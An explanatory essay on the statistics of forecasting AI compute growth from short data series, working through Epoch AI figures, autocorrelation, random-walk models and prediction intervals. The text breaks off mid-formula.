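# Scoring forecasts of AI compute growth when only a few years of data exist

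## What it means to say that compute grows by a fixed factor each year

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run AI systems. Developers do this calculation on specialised chips in data centres, and the amount has risen so steeply that analysts usually describe its growth by the factor it multiplies by each year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, puts that factor at 5 for the training of frontier language models, the largest of their day. Analysts quote similar numbers for the cost of training, chip sales and investment by technology companies.

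People use these numbers to make forecasts. AI systems have so far improved as compute has grown, so a view about how fast AI will improve usually includes a view about how fast compute will grow. But many of the series cover only three to six years, and a growth factor estimated from so few years is hard to test. Before testing a claim that compute grows 3x a year, we also need to know what it means, because two people who make it may have different quantities in mind, and one of them may not be predicting anything.

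### One rate in four notations

The growth factor, g, is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year. A quantity that grows 5x per year is 5 times as large after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three. Growth of 49% a year means g is 1.49.

Statisticians prefer the logarithm of the series, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition: a series with a constant growth factor becomes a straight line. The slope of that line is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm. The same slope in logarithms to base ten gives orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For 5x per year:

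- drift = ln 5 = 1.61 log units per year
- OOM per year = log₁₀ 5 = 0.70
- doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months

These measures are equivalent but give different impressions. If the doubling time lengthens from 5.2 months to 9, the annual growth factor falls from 5x to 2.5x. The change sounds modest in months, but over three years compute grows 125-fold at the faster rate and about 16-fold at the slower one.

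The notations also make it easy to check one claim against another. Epoch AI reports that the trend among the five largest language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. That is four orders of magnitude, which would take 4 / 0.70 ≈ 5.7 years at 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the reported rise is consistent with that rate.

### Which quantity is growing

The 5x figure describes the compute used in single training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to several samples ending in May of that year. Training compute for notable models, a class that includes highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones, had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, it had grown 5.3x a year since 2010, but only 4.2x a year after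 2018. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3x. Training compute for language models had grown 9.5x a year since June 2017, largely because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. After that, compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year.

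The cost of training runs is a separate series from their compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016. This is an amortized cost, so it includes only the share of the chips' value that the run uses up, which can be far less than the developer paid for the cluster. Epoch AI, which published the same growth rate, counts the hardware and energy of the final run but not staff pay, which made up 29–49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

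Another measure of compute is the supply of chips. To add up different models of chip, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Growth can then refer to the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter or to the total that exists. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Its longer series for the total, which covers only Nvidia's chips, grew about 2.3x a year from 2019.

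Capital expenditure (capex), company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is the slowest-growing of these series and the best documented. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Some of that money pays for buildings, and some for business that has little to do with AI.

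The table puts some of these rates, and the dashboard's figure for training cost, into all four notations (conversions by arithmetic).

| What grows | Growth factor per year | Drift (log units) | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language model training runs, since 2020 | 5x | 1.61 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 1.25 | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
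| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.92 | 0.40 | 9.1 months |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips, since 2019 | 2.3x | 0.83 | 0.36 | 10.0 months |
| Capex of five large companies, since GPT-4 | 1.7x | 0.53 | 0.23 | 15.7 months |

Somebody who wants "the" growth rate of AI compute can take anything from 2.3x to 5x out of this table without making a mistake.

### Stocks and flows

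The number of chips sold in a quarter is a flow, while the number in existence is a stock, equal to all past sales minus the chips that owners have retired. The two do not in general grow at the same rate, though people often assume they do.

Suppose the flow grows with constant drift μ, so that F(t) = F₀e^(μt), and the stock at the start is S₀. Ignoring retirements, the stock at time t is

S(t) = S₀ + (F₀/μ)(e^(μt) − 1).

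The stock's growth rate at any moment is F(t)/S(t). This equals μ from the start only if S₀ = F₀/μ, the stock that would have built up if the flow had always grown at rate μ. If S₀ has any other value, the stock and the flow grow at different rates, and the gap closes only as new sales come to make up nearly all of the stock.

An invented example shows how long this can take. Suppose yearly sales have grown sixfold a year for many years and reach 1 unit, which brings the stock to 1.2 units. Sales growth then drops abruptly to 2.5x a year. Sales in the next three years are 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, and the stock rises to 3.7, 9.95 and 25.6. The stock had also been growing sixfold a year, but its growth factors for these three years are 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6. Someone who tracked only the stock would see its growth factor fall by about half in the first year and keep falling for the next two, although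 sales growth changed only once.

Something like this seems to have happened to AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the computing power installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Those two rounded numbers imply that the stock grew almost fourfold in 2024.

The wording of a growth claim does not always show which quantity was measured. In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, which describes a stock, but the number came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. Someone checking the claim in 2027 could use either total capacity or quarterly sales, and might reach a different verdict with each.

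Some chips that have been sold may also not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running by then; if it takes two, about 12 million were. A constant delay has little effect on the growth factor when growth is steady, but it matters a great deal for a forecast that compute will reach a specific level by a specific date.

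### Spending times performance per dollar

Computing power bought equals dollars spent times computing power per dollar. Growth factors therefore multiply, and drifts add:

g(compute) = g(spending) × g(performance per dollar).

On its November dashboard, Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2x, close to the 5x a year it reports for training compute.

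The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 5x trend starts in 2020, while the 1.49x figure comes from only twelve quarters, 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. The 1.49x figure covers all AI chips sold, including those that never train a frontier model, and is based on their rated performance. It uses what Google and Amazon pay suppliers for their chips, but what customers pay Nvidia for its chips. It is also in constant 2025 dollars; without the inflation adjustment it would be 1.45x. Engineers can also get more computation from the same chips during a training run by keeping them busier, and rated performance per dollar doesn't include that gain.

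The identity holds exactly when all its terms come from one data set. Epoch AI publishes spending by quarter, and summing the quarters gives about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025 (arithmetic, in 2025 dollars). It also reports how much more performance a dollar bought in each year than in the year before. Multiplying gives the growth in computing power sold:

| | 2024 over 2023 | 2025 over 2024 |
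|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1x | 1.6x |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23x | 1.91x |
| Computing power sold (product) | 3.8x | 3.1x |

Compute growth looks fairly steady across the two years, yet its sources changed almost completely. In 2024 money did most of the work, and better chips supplied about 15% of the growth in log terms. In 2025 they supplied 57%, because buyers had moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A smooth compute trend can sit on top of two components that are nothing like smooth, and one good year for each is a thin basis for expecting their product to stay put. (The 3.1x for 2025 is also not the 2.7x quoted above, although both come from Epoch AI. The units differ, and so do the dates of the estimates.)

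### Where the numbers come from

Few of these series are direct measurements. Capex comes closest, because listed companies must report their spending. But Epoch AI found that companies define capex differently on their earnings calls, with only some including finance leases, so it built a consistent measure from their filings.

Estimating chip sales takes more inference. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, divides it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides by an estimated price per chip. For Google's chips, it starts with the revenue of their supplier, Broadcom, estimates Google's share, and calculates a price from the cost of parts plus a profit margin. Epoch AI notes that most of the resulting 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

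Companies occasionally disclose figures that can be used to check chip estimates. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were reasonably close, at 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was less accurate, at 2.5 million chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

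Errors like these distort the growth factor only when their relative size changes over time. If every estimate in a series is 20% too high, the growth factor stays the same, but an error confined to the newest chips, for which there is the least evidence, changes it. Changes in coverage can also affect measured growth. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but in 2024 for the other makers, so part of the rise comes from makers being added to the data. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the added makers accounted for less than 10% of production when they entered the data.

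Training compute is the hardest to estimate. When a developer publishes a language model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trained on, analysts multiply the two and allow about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure Epoch AI uses. Developers of closed models mostly stopped publishing such details, so the compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI's own estimates, and many later models have no published estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is much more likely that somebody has since done a larger run without publishing the figure than that nobody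 has. The evidence for the 5x trend is therefore weakest in the most recent period, the one from which a forecaster would want to extrapolate.

### Description, condition or forecast

"Training compute grows 5x a year" can describe the past. Epoch AI makes this kind of claim when it says that compute "has been growing" at that rate since 2020. Such a claim can be wrong if the data are bad or the fit is poor, and later revisions may correct it, but nothing that happens in 2027 can refute it.

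Other claims are conditional. Epoch AI wrote that if the capex trend continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. This follows from the 2025 total by multiplication, so no outcome could count against it. If the companies had spent half as much, that would only mean the trend had not continued. Epoch AI added that companies and analysts expected slower growth, so it would be unfair to score the $770 billion as its forecast, though readers often overlook the "if" in such claims.

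Only an unconditional forecast can be scored, and most statements offered as one lack something that scoring requires. Epoch AI writes that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030". In 2024 it called growth of 4–5x a year "likely to hold in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs." Both statements come close to being predictions, but the first gives no probability, and the second gives no date and makes exceptions broad enough to excuse almost any miss.

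Epoch AI came closer to a forecast that can be scored in May 2026, when it suggested that global compute would grow in 2026 at about the 3x rate of 2025. This gives a year and a number, but scoring it would also require knowing whether it refers to the stock or the flow, how far from 3x still counts as correct, and how confident the forecaster was. A complete version might read, "On 30 June 2027, Epoch AI's estimate of all H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 will be between 2.5 and 3.5 times its estimate for the end of 2025, with 80% probability." The range and probability here are only illustrative. The forecast also needs to include the date of the estimate because figures for past years can still be revised, as happened with Trainium2.

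## How much a short series can say about its growth rate

The range in that example forecast was invented. A real range has to start from the uncertainty in the past growth rate, which can be surprisingly large even with a few dozen data points if most of them duplicate information from neighbouring points.

### Fitting a line to logarithms

To estimate a growth factor, an analyst takes the logarithm of each observation and fits a straight line by least squares. Write y for the natural logarithm of the series and t for time in years. The slope is

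b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. The slope b estimates the drift, and e^b is the growth factor. The precision of b depends on how far the points scatter around the line and how widely they spread in time:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)², with s² = Σ(residual²) / (n − 2)

A residual is the gap between a point and the line, and n is the number of points. The 90% confidence interval for the drift is b plus or minus a multiple of this standard error, and for fifteen points that multiple is 1.77. Exponentiating both ends of the interval gives an interval for the growth factor.

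The formula is correct only if the logarithm of compute followed a straight line over time, with noise that was about the same size throughout and independent from one quarter to the next. Of these assumptions, independence causes the largest errors when it fails.

Epoch AI used this method for its January 2026 estimate of 3.3x growth a year since 2022, and took the 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x directly from the standard error of the slope. In natural logs that interval is 1.19 ± 0.21, which implies a standard error of about 0.12 with about fifteen quarters of data.

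### Fourteen quarters of chip sales

Along with the claim, Epoch AI published its estimates for each chip in each quarter. The table below shows the total for each quarter beside the value from a line fitted to all fourteen quarters (arithmetic). It leaves out the first quarter of 2022 and the last of 2025, which the estimates cover only in part.

| Quarter | Computing power sold (thousand H100-equivalents) | Distance from fitted line |
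|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | +19% |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | −13% |
| Q4 2022 | 91 | −24% |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | −30% |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | +4% |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | +19% |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | +14% |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | +41% |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | +21% |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | +5% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | +4% |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718 | +6% |
| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | −16% |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | −23% |

The fitted line rises 3.9x a year (90% interval 3.5x to 4.3x), faster than the published 3.3x. Adding a single point to the end of the series lowers the estimate to 3.4x, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.0x. That point is the last quarter of 2025, which includes only about one month of Nvidia's and Google's sales and none of AMD's. Epoch AI may have included this partial quarter, since 3.4x is close to the published figure, but an earlier version of the estimates could also explain why its figure is lower than 3.9x.

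The largest gap in the table, 41% in the first quarter of 2024, occurs because AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data in that quarter. They accounted for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter, and the line is fitted to quarterly sales. Epoch AI called the effect minimal because their share of all the computing power sold up to that point was small, about 9%. A fit to Nvidia and Google alone over the same fourteen quarters avoids the jump and gives a lower growth rate.

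### Why fifteen quarters may be worth five

The distances from the line in the last column, called residuals, come in runs, with three quarters below the line, then eight above it, then two below. Independent noise would change sign about every other quarter. Statisticians call a series autocorrelated when each value tends to resemble the one before it, and they measure this by the correlation ρ between neighbouring values. For these residuals, ρ is about 0.5 (arithmetic).

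Autocorrelation makes the usual standard error too small. Suppose the noise in one quarter has correlation ρ with the noise in the next, ρ² with the quarter after that, and so on. The variance of an average of many such values is larger than it would be with independent noise by a factor of

1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + … = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The same factor is a fair approximation for the slope of a trend line. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective number of observations, which is the number of independent points that would be as informative as the dependent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor. The arithmetic below shows the effect on the published interval, with ρ as an assumption.

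| ρ | Variance factor | Effective number of observations, out of 15 | 90% interval around 3.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 15 | 2.7x to 4.1x |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 8 | 2.5x to 4.4x |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5 | 2.3x to 4.7x |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.0x to 5.4x |

At an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.5, fifteen quarters carry about as much information about the growth rate as five independent ones. This count comes from dividing by 3, a factor that strictly applies only to long series. With fifteen points, autocorrelation raises the variance of the slope by a factor of only 2.2, but it also makes the residuals understate the noise, and the two effects together amount to a factor of 2.9. An analyst who treated the series as five observations would also multiply the standard error by 2.35 instead of 1.77, which widens the range for growth to about 2.0x to 5.3x.

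Fifteen quarters are also too few to estimate ρ well. The estimate from the residuals tends to be too low in short series, because fitting the line to the data removes part of every long swing from the residuals.

### A fixed line or a wandering one

The analysis so far assumes that noise fades. Under a growth model without that assumption, a short series is even less informative about its growth rate.

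In the fixed-line model, the logarithm of sales fluctuates around one straight line. A shipping delay that moves sales from March to April fits this model, because one quarter is weak, the next is strong, and the series soon returns to where it would have been without the delay. In a random walk with drift, each quarter's logarithm equals the last one plus the drift and a new shock, and the series has no tendency to return to its earlier path. For example, if a large buyer cancels an expansion and then grows at the old rate from the lower level, sales stay permanently below the path they were on.

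For a random walk, the natural estimate of the drift is the average change per year:

estimated drift = (y_last − y_first) / T

where T is the number of years between the first and last observation. All the values in between cancel out. With a yearly volatility of σ, the standard error is σ/√T, and the number of observations does not appear in it at all.

Quarterly data don't help estimate the drift more precisely. Four quarterly shocks add up to one yearly shock, so each has a standard deviation of σ/2. Over T years there are 4T of them, and the standard error of their average is (σ/2)/√(4T) = σ/(4√T). Multiplying by four to get a yearly rate gives σ/√T, the same as with yearly data. Daily sales figures would give the same result. More frequent data do improve the estimate of σ, and therefore of how uncertain the drift is, but they don't make the drift much less uncertain.

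If the series follows a fixed trend line with independent noise of standard deviation σ_e, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is roughly (σ_e/T)√(12/n), where n is the number of evenly spaced observations and T is the number of years they span. Quadrupling the number of observations over the same years therefore halves the standard error. An analyst who treats monthly or quarterly points as independent will calculate this smaller standard error even if the points are not independent.

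The choice of model matters a good deal for the chip data. Quarterly sales rose about 55-fold between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, or 3.4x a year over three and a quarter years. The quarterly changes imply a yearly volatility of 0.38, so the standard error of the drift is 0.38/√3.25 = 0.21, and the 90% interval runs from 2.4x to 5.0x. The fixed line with independent noise gave 3.5x to 4.3x from the same fourteen numbers. By the standard-error calculation above, an analyst would need about twelve years of data at a volatility of 0.38 to know the growth factor to within 20% either way.

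One check on which model is right is the correlation between successive quarterly changes. If the noise around a fixed line is independent, a high quarter makes one change too large and the next too small, so the correlation should be −0.5. If the noise persists with ρ = 0.5, it should be −0.25, and for a random walk it should be zero. In the fourteen quarters it is +0.15, with a standard error of about 0.28 (arithmetic). That counts against independent noise, but it cannot distinguish a random walk from a line with moderately persistent noise, because the two predictions differ by less than one standard error. Distinguishing them would take many years of data, since a three-year series has had little time either to keep returning to its old line or to drift away from it.

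A forecaster therefore has to choose a model partly on grounds other than the data. For AI chips, a random walk seems to me the more natural choice only in that factories, orders and budgets build on the previous year's level. But production limits can also postpone sales without cancelling them, so a shortfall in one year may be made up later. The forecast interval should allow for both possibilities.

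A short span also makes the growth rate of training compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For February 2022 to May 2024, it estimated 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. It concluded that both estimates were consistent with its earlier one and that the trend had held. But the wider interval includes both growth that had nearly stopped by this field's standards and growth of more than tenfold a year, so the recent data are very weak evidence that the trend had held.

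Adding earlier years lengthens the series but often changes what it measures. Epoch AI's 2.3x growth rate since 2019 covers more years than the sales data, but it describes the accumulated stock of one company's chips.

### Other ways in which points repeat each other

Some of the dependence in the chip data comes from bookkeeping. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about four weeks after the calendar quarters, so an estimate for July to September combines the fiscal quarters ending in July and October. If sales are spread evenly over each fiscal quarter, a calendar quarter takes about a third of one and two thirds of the next. Independent errors in the fiscal quarters then produce a calculated correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring calendar quarters, even if the market itself causes none.

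A single product generation can cause the same error in many consecutive quarters. Epoch AI's shipment figures for Nvidia depend on chip prices, which come from reports and analysts' estimates, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. The H100 and its successor, the H200, supplied more than half of all the computing power sold in six consecutive quarters, from the second of 2023 to the third of 2024 (arithmetic). If the price estimate for these chips is 10% too low, the figures for all six quarters are too high. An analyst would see six points in a neat line and might mistake that for precision.

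Series that look separate are linked when they depend on the same supplier. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. A delay at Nvidia therefore affects chip sales, its customers' capex and the size of their data centres. Fast growth in all three may reflect a single product launch.

Trailing twelve-month sums are correlated by construction. Companies and analysts use them to smooth out seasonal variation, but two successive quarterly values share three of their four quarters. If the quarterly shocks are independent and of equal size, the correlations between values one, two and three quarters apart are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance factor is then 1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4, so twelve such sums, one per quarter for three years, carry only as much information as three separate yearly totals.

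When both are available, it is better to estimate growth from yearly or quarterly additions than from a cumulative stock. Each point in a stock contains nearly everything in the one before, so a fitted line has small residuals, and a standard error calculated from them is close to meaningless. By the estimates in Epoch AI's January table, 76% of all the computing power sold up to September 2025 had already been sold by June.

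### Nine records from five sites

Some series include only record values, so they have few points to begin with. In a June 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. Its table lists nine observed records up to May 2026, although the method description gives the number as ten. The records in the table run from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus.

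An ordinary regression on the nine points gives 3.3x, with a 90% interval of 2.9x to 3.7x (arithmetic). That interval seems narrow for nine estimates made mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. To account for errors in these estimates, Epoch AI assumed that its estimate for a record site is within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity, and within three months of the true date, 80% of the time. It then ran 1,000 simulations in which it shifted the data by random errors, picked out the records again and refitted the line. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative and does not claim that it is a true confidence interval.

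Independent errors of the assumed size would scatter the points around the line by about 0.31 log units, but the actual scatter is only 0.12 (arithmetic). Either the estimates are more accurate than Epoch AI thinks, or their errors are shared, for instance because Epoch AI converts electrical power into computing capacity in a similar way at most sites. A shared error shifts all the points together without adding scatter.

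Using only records also smooths the series, because a record can only rise. The estimated capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, fell from 280,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents between July and September 2025, but the record series did not change because a larger site already held the record. Overestimates are more likely than underestimates to become records. The nine points come from only five sites. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears three times, each time with an expansion, so a mistake about its chips would affect a third of the sample.

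When there are long gaps between records, the estimated growth rate depends on when it is measured. In June, Epoch AI expected that Colossus 2 would soon reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to its trend around the end of that year. Even if all of this happened on schedule, a fit made in the middle of the gap would show slower growth.

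### What the start date does

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published a newer growth rate for quarterly chip sales, 2.5x a year since 2024, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026. The headline rate had fallen from 3.3x to 2.5x within ten months, and the new rate was below the entire January interval. Epoch AI links the sixfold growth of 2023 to the arrival of Nvidia's H100 and the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

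The January estimate may not have been wrong, and growth may not have slowed sharply in 2026. Readers can check this by fitting the quarters in the January table from different starting points, always ending in the third quarter of 2025. The check is arithmetic, and its intervals assume independent noise.

| First quarter in the fit | Number of quarters | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
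| Q2 2022 | 14 | 3.9x | 3.5x to 4.3x |
| Q1 2023 | 11 | 3.8x | 3.2x to 4.4x |
| Q3 2023 | 9 | 3.1x | 2.8x to 3.5x |
| Q1 2024 | 7 | 2.7x | 2.5x to 3.0x |

The estimates published in January already implied 2.7x for the period since 2024. Most of the difference between the two headline figures therefore comes from leaving out 2022 and 2023, and only a small part comes from new quarters and revised estimates.

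The first and last intervals in the table do not overlap, even though the first uses all seven quarters of data that the last is based on. That would be very unlikely if growth had followed one straight line with independent noise. The intervals are too narrow because the model behind them is wrong, and the published interval has the same fault. With ρ = 0.5, the January interval runs from 2.3x to 4.7x, which includes 2.5x.

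Even if correct, the January interval covers only the average growth rate from 2022 to 2025, a period that includes the sixfold year. The October estimate covers a different period, so both can be accurate. A range for later quarters would also have to allow for future shocks, which a confidence interval for the average does not. Refuting the January estimate would require fitting the same years again with better data and getting a clearly different answer. The October result does count against quoting 3.3x as though it were a constant that applied equally to every year.

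The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. A line fitted from late 2022, just before the H100 surge, will be steeper than one fitted from just after it. Starting in 2024 has an advantage unrelated to the growth rate, because the data include all the major makers from that year on. But an analyst who picks the start after looking at the chart has used the data twice, first to find where the line bends and then to estimate the slope after it, and the standard error reflects only the second use. It is better to fix the start by a rule before fitting, or to show results for several start dates, as in the table.

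Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant. With so few quarters, that is only weak evidence that growth held steady. If quarterly changes stay as volatile as they were in 2024 and 2025, comparing the two halves of the period would detect a slowdown only if the growth factor fell by about a third, say from 3x to 2x. This is rough arithmetic, and a proper test for a change in trend would need more care. Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowdown could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet counted any sales of them by the end of July. Six days after the October estimate, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips had doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, about half the computing power that all makers together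 sold in the third quarter of 2025.

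## How wide a forecast from a short trend should be

Even someone who knew the exact average growth rate of the past three years could not predict exactly how much computing power companies will buy next year, because a chip may ship late or a large buyer may change its budget. A confidence interval for past growth leaves such events out, so it is too narrow to use as a range for a future value.

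### Intervals for the past and for the future

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the drift that produced the past data. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. More data can shrink a confidence interval toward zero width, but a prediction interval must still be wide enough to allow for future shocks.

Most published intervals for the growth of compute are confidence intervals, even when they describe the future. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits one line to the compute of frontier training runs, which rose 4.8x a year (90% interval 4.1x to 5.6x), and another to the compute that a one-year run could reach, which rose 3.2x a year (2.3x to 4.3x). To forecast when the lines would meet, it resamples the data many times, refits both lines each time and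 records when they cross. The spread of those dates measures uncertainty about where the lines lie, but not the possibility that compute departs from its line after the last data point.

Intervals for future values also tend to be too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, blames this partly on analysts choosing the wrong model and partly on conditions changing after they fit it. *Forecast Combination* (2016), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, cites a study in which intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71–87% of the time. Standard formulas often treat estimated parameters as if they were exact. Chatfield considers this a minor fault in long series but warns that it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, and an annual series on AI spending may have only four.

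### Where the error comes from

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the forecast error for a random walk with drift, including the error from estimating its parameters. They assume that the yearly shocks, n, are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the volatility. If y is the logarithm of the series and μ the drift, then after τ years the series has reached

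y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ).

The forecaster does not know μ and uses the average of the last m yearly changes, μ̂, instead. The forecast is

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ,

and subtracting it from the outcome gives

error = (μ − μ̂)τ + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ).

The first term is the mistake in the drift, repeated every year. The estimated drift has the standard error from the previous section, here σ/√m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so this term contributes σ²τ²/m. The second term is the sum of τ future shocks, which contributes σ²τ. Past shocks cause the first and future shocks the second, so the two are independent and their variances add up:

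variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With σ known, the error divided by σ√(τ + τ²/m) would follow a normal distribution. In practice the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same m changes. Dividing by the estimate σ̂ gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose tails are heavier the fewer the data. The 90% prediction interval for the logarithm is therefore

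ŷ(t+τ) ± t × σ̂ × √(τ + τ²/m),

where t is the value that the distribution exceeds 5% of the time. Converting back from logarithms turns "plus or minus" into "multiplied or divided by".

Shocks contribute most of the variance at short horizons, but the contribution of the drift error grows with the square of the horizon and equals that of the shocks when τ = m. In a three-year forecast from three yearly changes, half of the variance therefore comes from not knowing the past growth rate.

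### An example with growth of 1.7x a year

Epoch AI reports that the capex of five large technology companies has grown 1.7x a year. The table assumes a series with that growth rate and an estimated volatility of 0.2. It shows the calculated factor by which the outcome could lie above or below the forecast, at 90% probability, as each source of uncertainty is added.

| Sources included | 1 year ahead, m = 3 | 3 years ahead, m = 3 | 1 year ahead, m = 5 | 3 years ahead, m = 5 |
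|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 1.39 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.77 |
| Shocks and drift error | 1.46 | 2.24 | 1.43 | 2.06 |
| Shocks, drift error and unknown volatility (Student t) | 1.96 | 4.18 | 1.60 | 2.54 |

With three yearly changes, the forecast for next year is growth of 1.7x, give or take a factor of 2.0, so the interval runs from 0.87x to 3.3x and includes a fall in spending. Over three years, the central forecast is 4.9x and the interval runs from 1.2x to 21x. Two more years of data reduce the margin to a factor of 1.6 for the one-year forecast and 2.5 for the three-year forecast, so the three-year interval narrows to 1.9x to 12.5x.

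The 90% confidence interval for the drift, calculated from the same three changes, corresponds to growth of 1.2x to 2.4x a year. Compounding its two ends over three years gives a factor of 2.7 either way, well below 4.2.

Most of the extra width at m = 3 comes from the t distribution. It accounts for 44% of the three-year forecast interval in log terms, compared with 17% for the drift error and 40% for the shocks themselves. Three changes give only a very rough estimate of volatility. If the estimate is 0.2, the 90% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.12 to 0.88. The three changes may have been similar by luck, and the t distribution widens the forecast interval to allow for that. At m = 5, the confidence interval for the same estimate shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.47, which is the main reason two more years help so much.

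Quarterly data can narrow the range for the volatility too. The fourteen quarters of chip sales in the previous section contain thirteen quarterly changes, with a yearly volatility of 0.38. In quarterly steps (m = 13, τ = 4, quarterly volatility 0.19), the formula gives a factor of 2.2 for one year ahead, compared with 3.6 for three yearly changes with the same volatility. Sales had grown 3.4x a year, so the prediction interval for the following year runs from 1.6x to 7.4x, while the confidence interval for the drift ran from 2.4x to 5.0x. The gain depends on the quarterly shocks being independent. If strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters, the volatility over a full year is higher than the estimate from quarterly changes.

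### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

The formula is correct if the series is a random walk with constant drift and volatility, but nobody can establish that from a few years of data. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested it on other technologies. They collected cost series for 66 products, including chemicals, memory chips, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each product, they started from a past year, estimated drift and volatility from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast every later year in the series. They then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 made for 20 years ahead or less.

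The errors grew with the horizon τ much as τ + τ²/m predicts. Lengthening the estimation window m reduced them about as much as the formula implies, which is evidence that drift and volatility did not change too much. But mean squared errors were about twice the predicted size, and Farmer and Lafond rejected the simple version of the model.

They repaired it by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

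change in y = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1),

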